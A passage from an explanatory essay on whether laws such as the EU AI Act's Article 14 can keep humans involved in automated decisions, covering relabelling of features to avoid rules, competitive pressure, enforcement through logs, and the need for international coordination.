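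A company can try to avoid the rules without breaking the law. It might describe its software as preparing decisions instead of making them, as SCHUFA did. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, whether AI in a regulated product performs a safety function depends on the purpose the developer gives it, and a system intended only for convenience or efficiency doesn't perform one. This gives developers some room, and possibly a reason, to describe the same feature as serving convenience or efficiency instead of safety.

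### Does a common rule remove the penalty?

Unlike a single developer or employer, a law can let companies that want to keep a person involved in decisions do so without losing business to competitors that don't. If every insurer in a market has to pay $5 for a person to review each claim, none can undercut the others by dropping the review, though customers pay a little more. Developers also benefit, because their customers have a reason to pay for products that make review quick and effective.

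This is a good reply to the claim that competition makes human involvement impossible, but insurers would still compete to do the cheapest review that regulators accept. An insurer that cheated could undercut those that reviewed claims properly, so the common rule protects honest insurers only if regulators can detect cheating.

Truck drivers' hours are a useful comparison. A tired driver who keeps going saves the company money but endangers other people, so the EU limits driving time. It also requires trucks to carry a tachograph, which records when they move, so inspectors can check the rule without guessing how tired anyone was. The AI Act has a somewhat similar requirement that organizations keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. If the logs included review times, inspectors could easily find someone who approved 900 rejections in an hour. They would still need planted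 errors or repeat reviews to find someone who kept each file open for four minutes and ignored it.

The rule also has to cover a company's competitors. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems' output is used there, so an American developer that wants European customers can't avoid Article 14 by staying in California. But a European manufacturer that has to pay more people may still lose sales in Asia to a rival that doesn't. This is why *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that such rules depend on international coordination.

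### What this means for the claim that demand decides

Lawmakers' recent decisions give some support to Barnett and colleagues, who expect restrictions on highly advantageous technologies to fail. The EU postponed its oversight duties before most of them took effect, the UK made full automation easier, and California's governor vetoed protections for truck drivers and employees. Businesses that want cheaper automation also employ voters and donate to politicians, so their demand affects the law as well as the market.

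But these events don't show that demand alone decides whether humans stay involved. The EU delayed Article 14 by 16 months for most systems but didn't repeal it. Where a rule is specific and enforceable, buyers can choose only what it allows. California's insurers need a qualified professional to refuse care however cheap the software becomes, and East Coast ports can't fully automate before 2030 even if shipping companies would pay for it.

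Better AI could weaken the case for some of these rules even if nobody evades them. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If AI eventually makes fewer harmful mistakes alone than with a human supervisor, companies could argue that removing the supervisor serves that aim. Lawmakers who also want people to keep their influence over institutions would need to write that goal into the law and persuade voters to pay for human supervisors who no longer make decisions more accurate.
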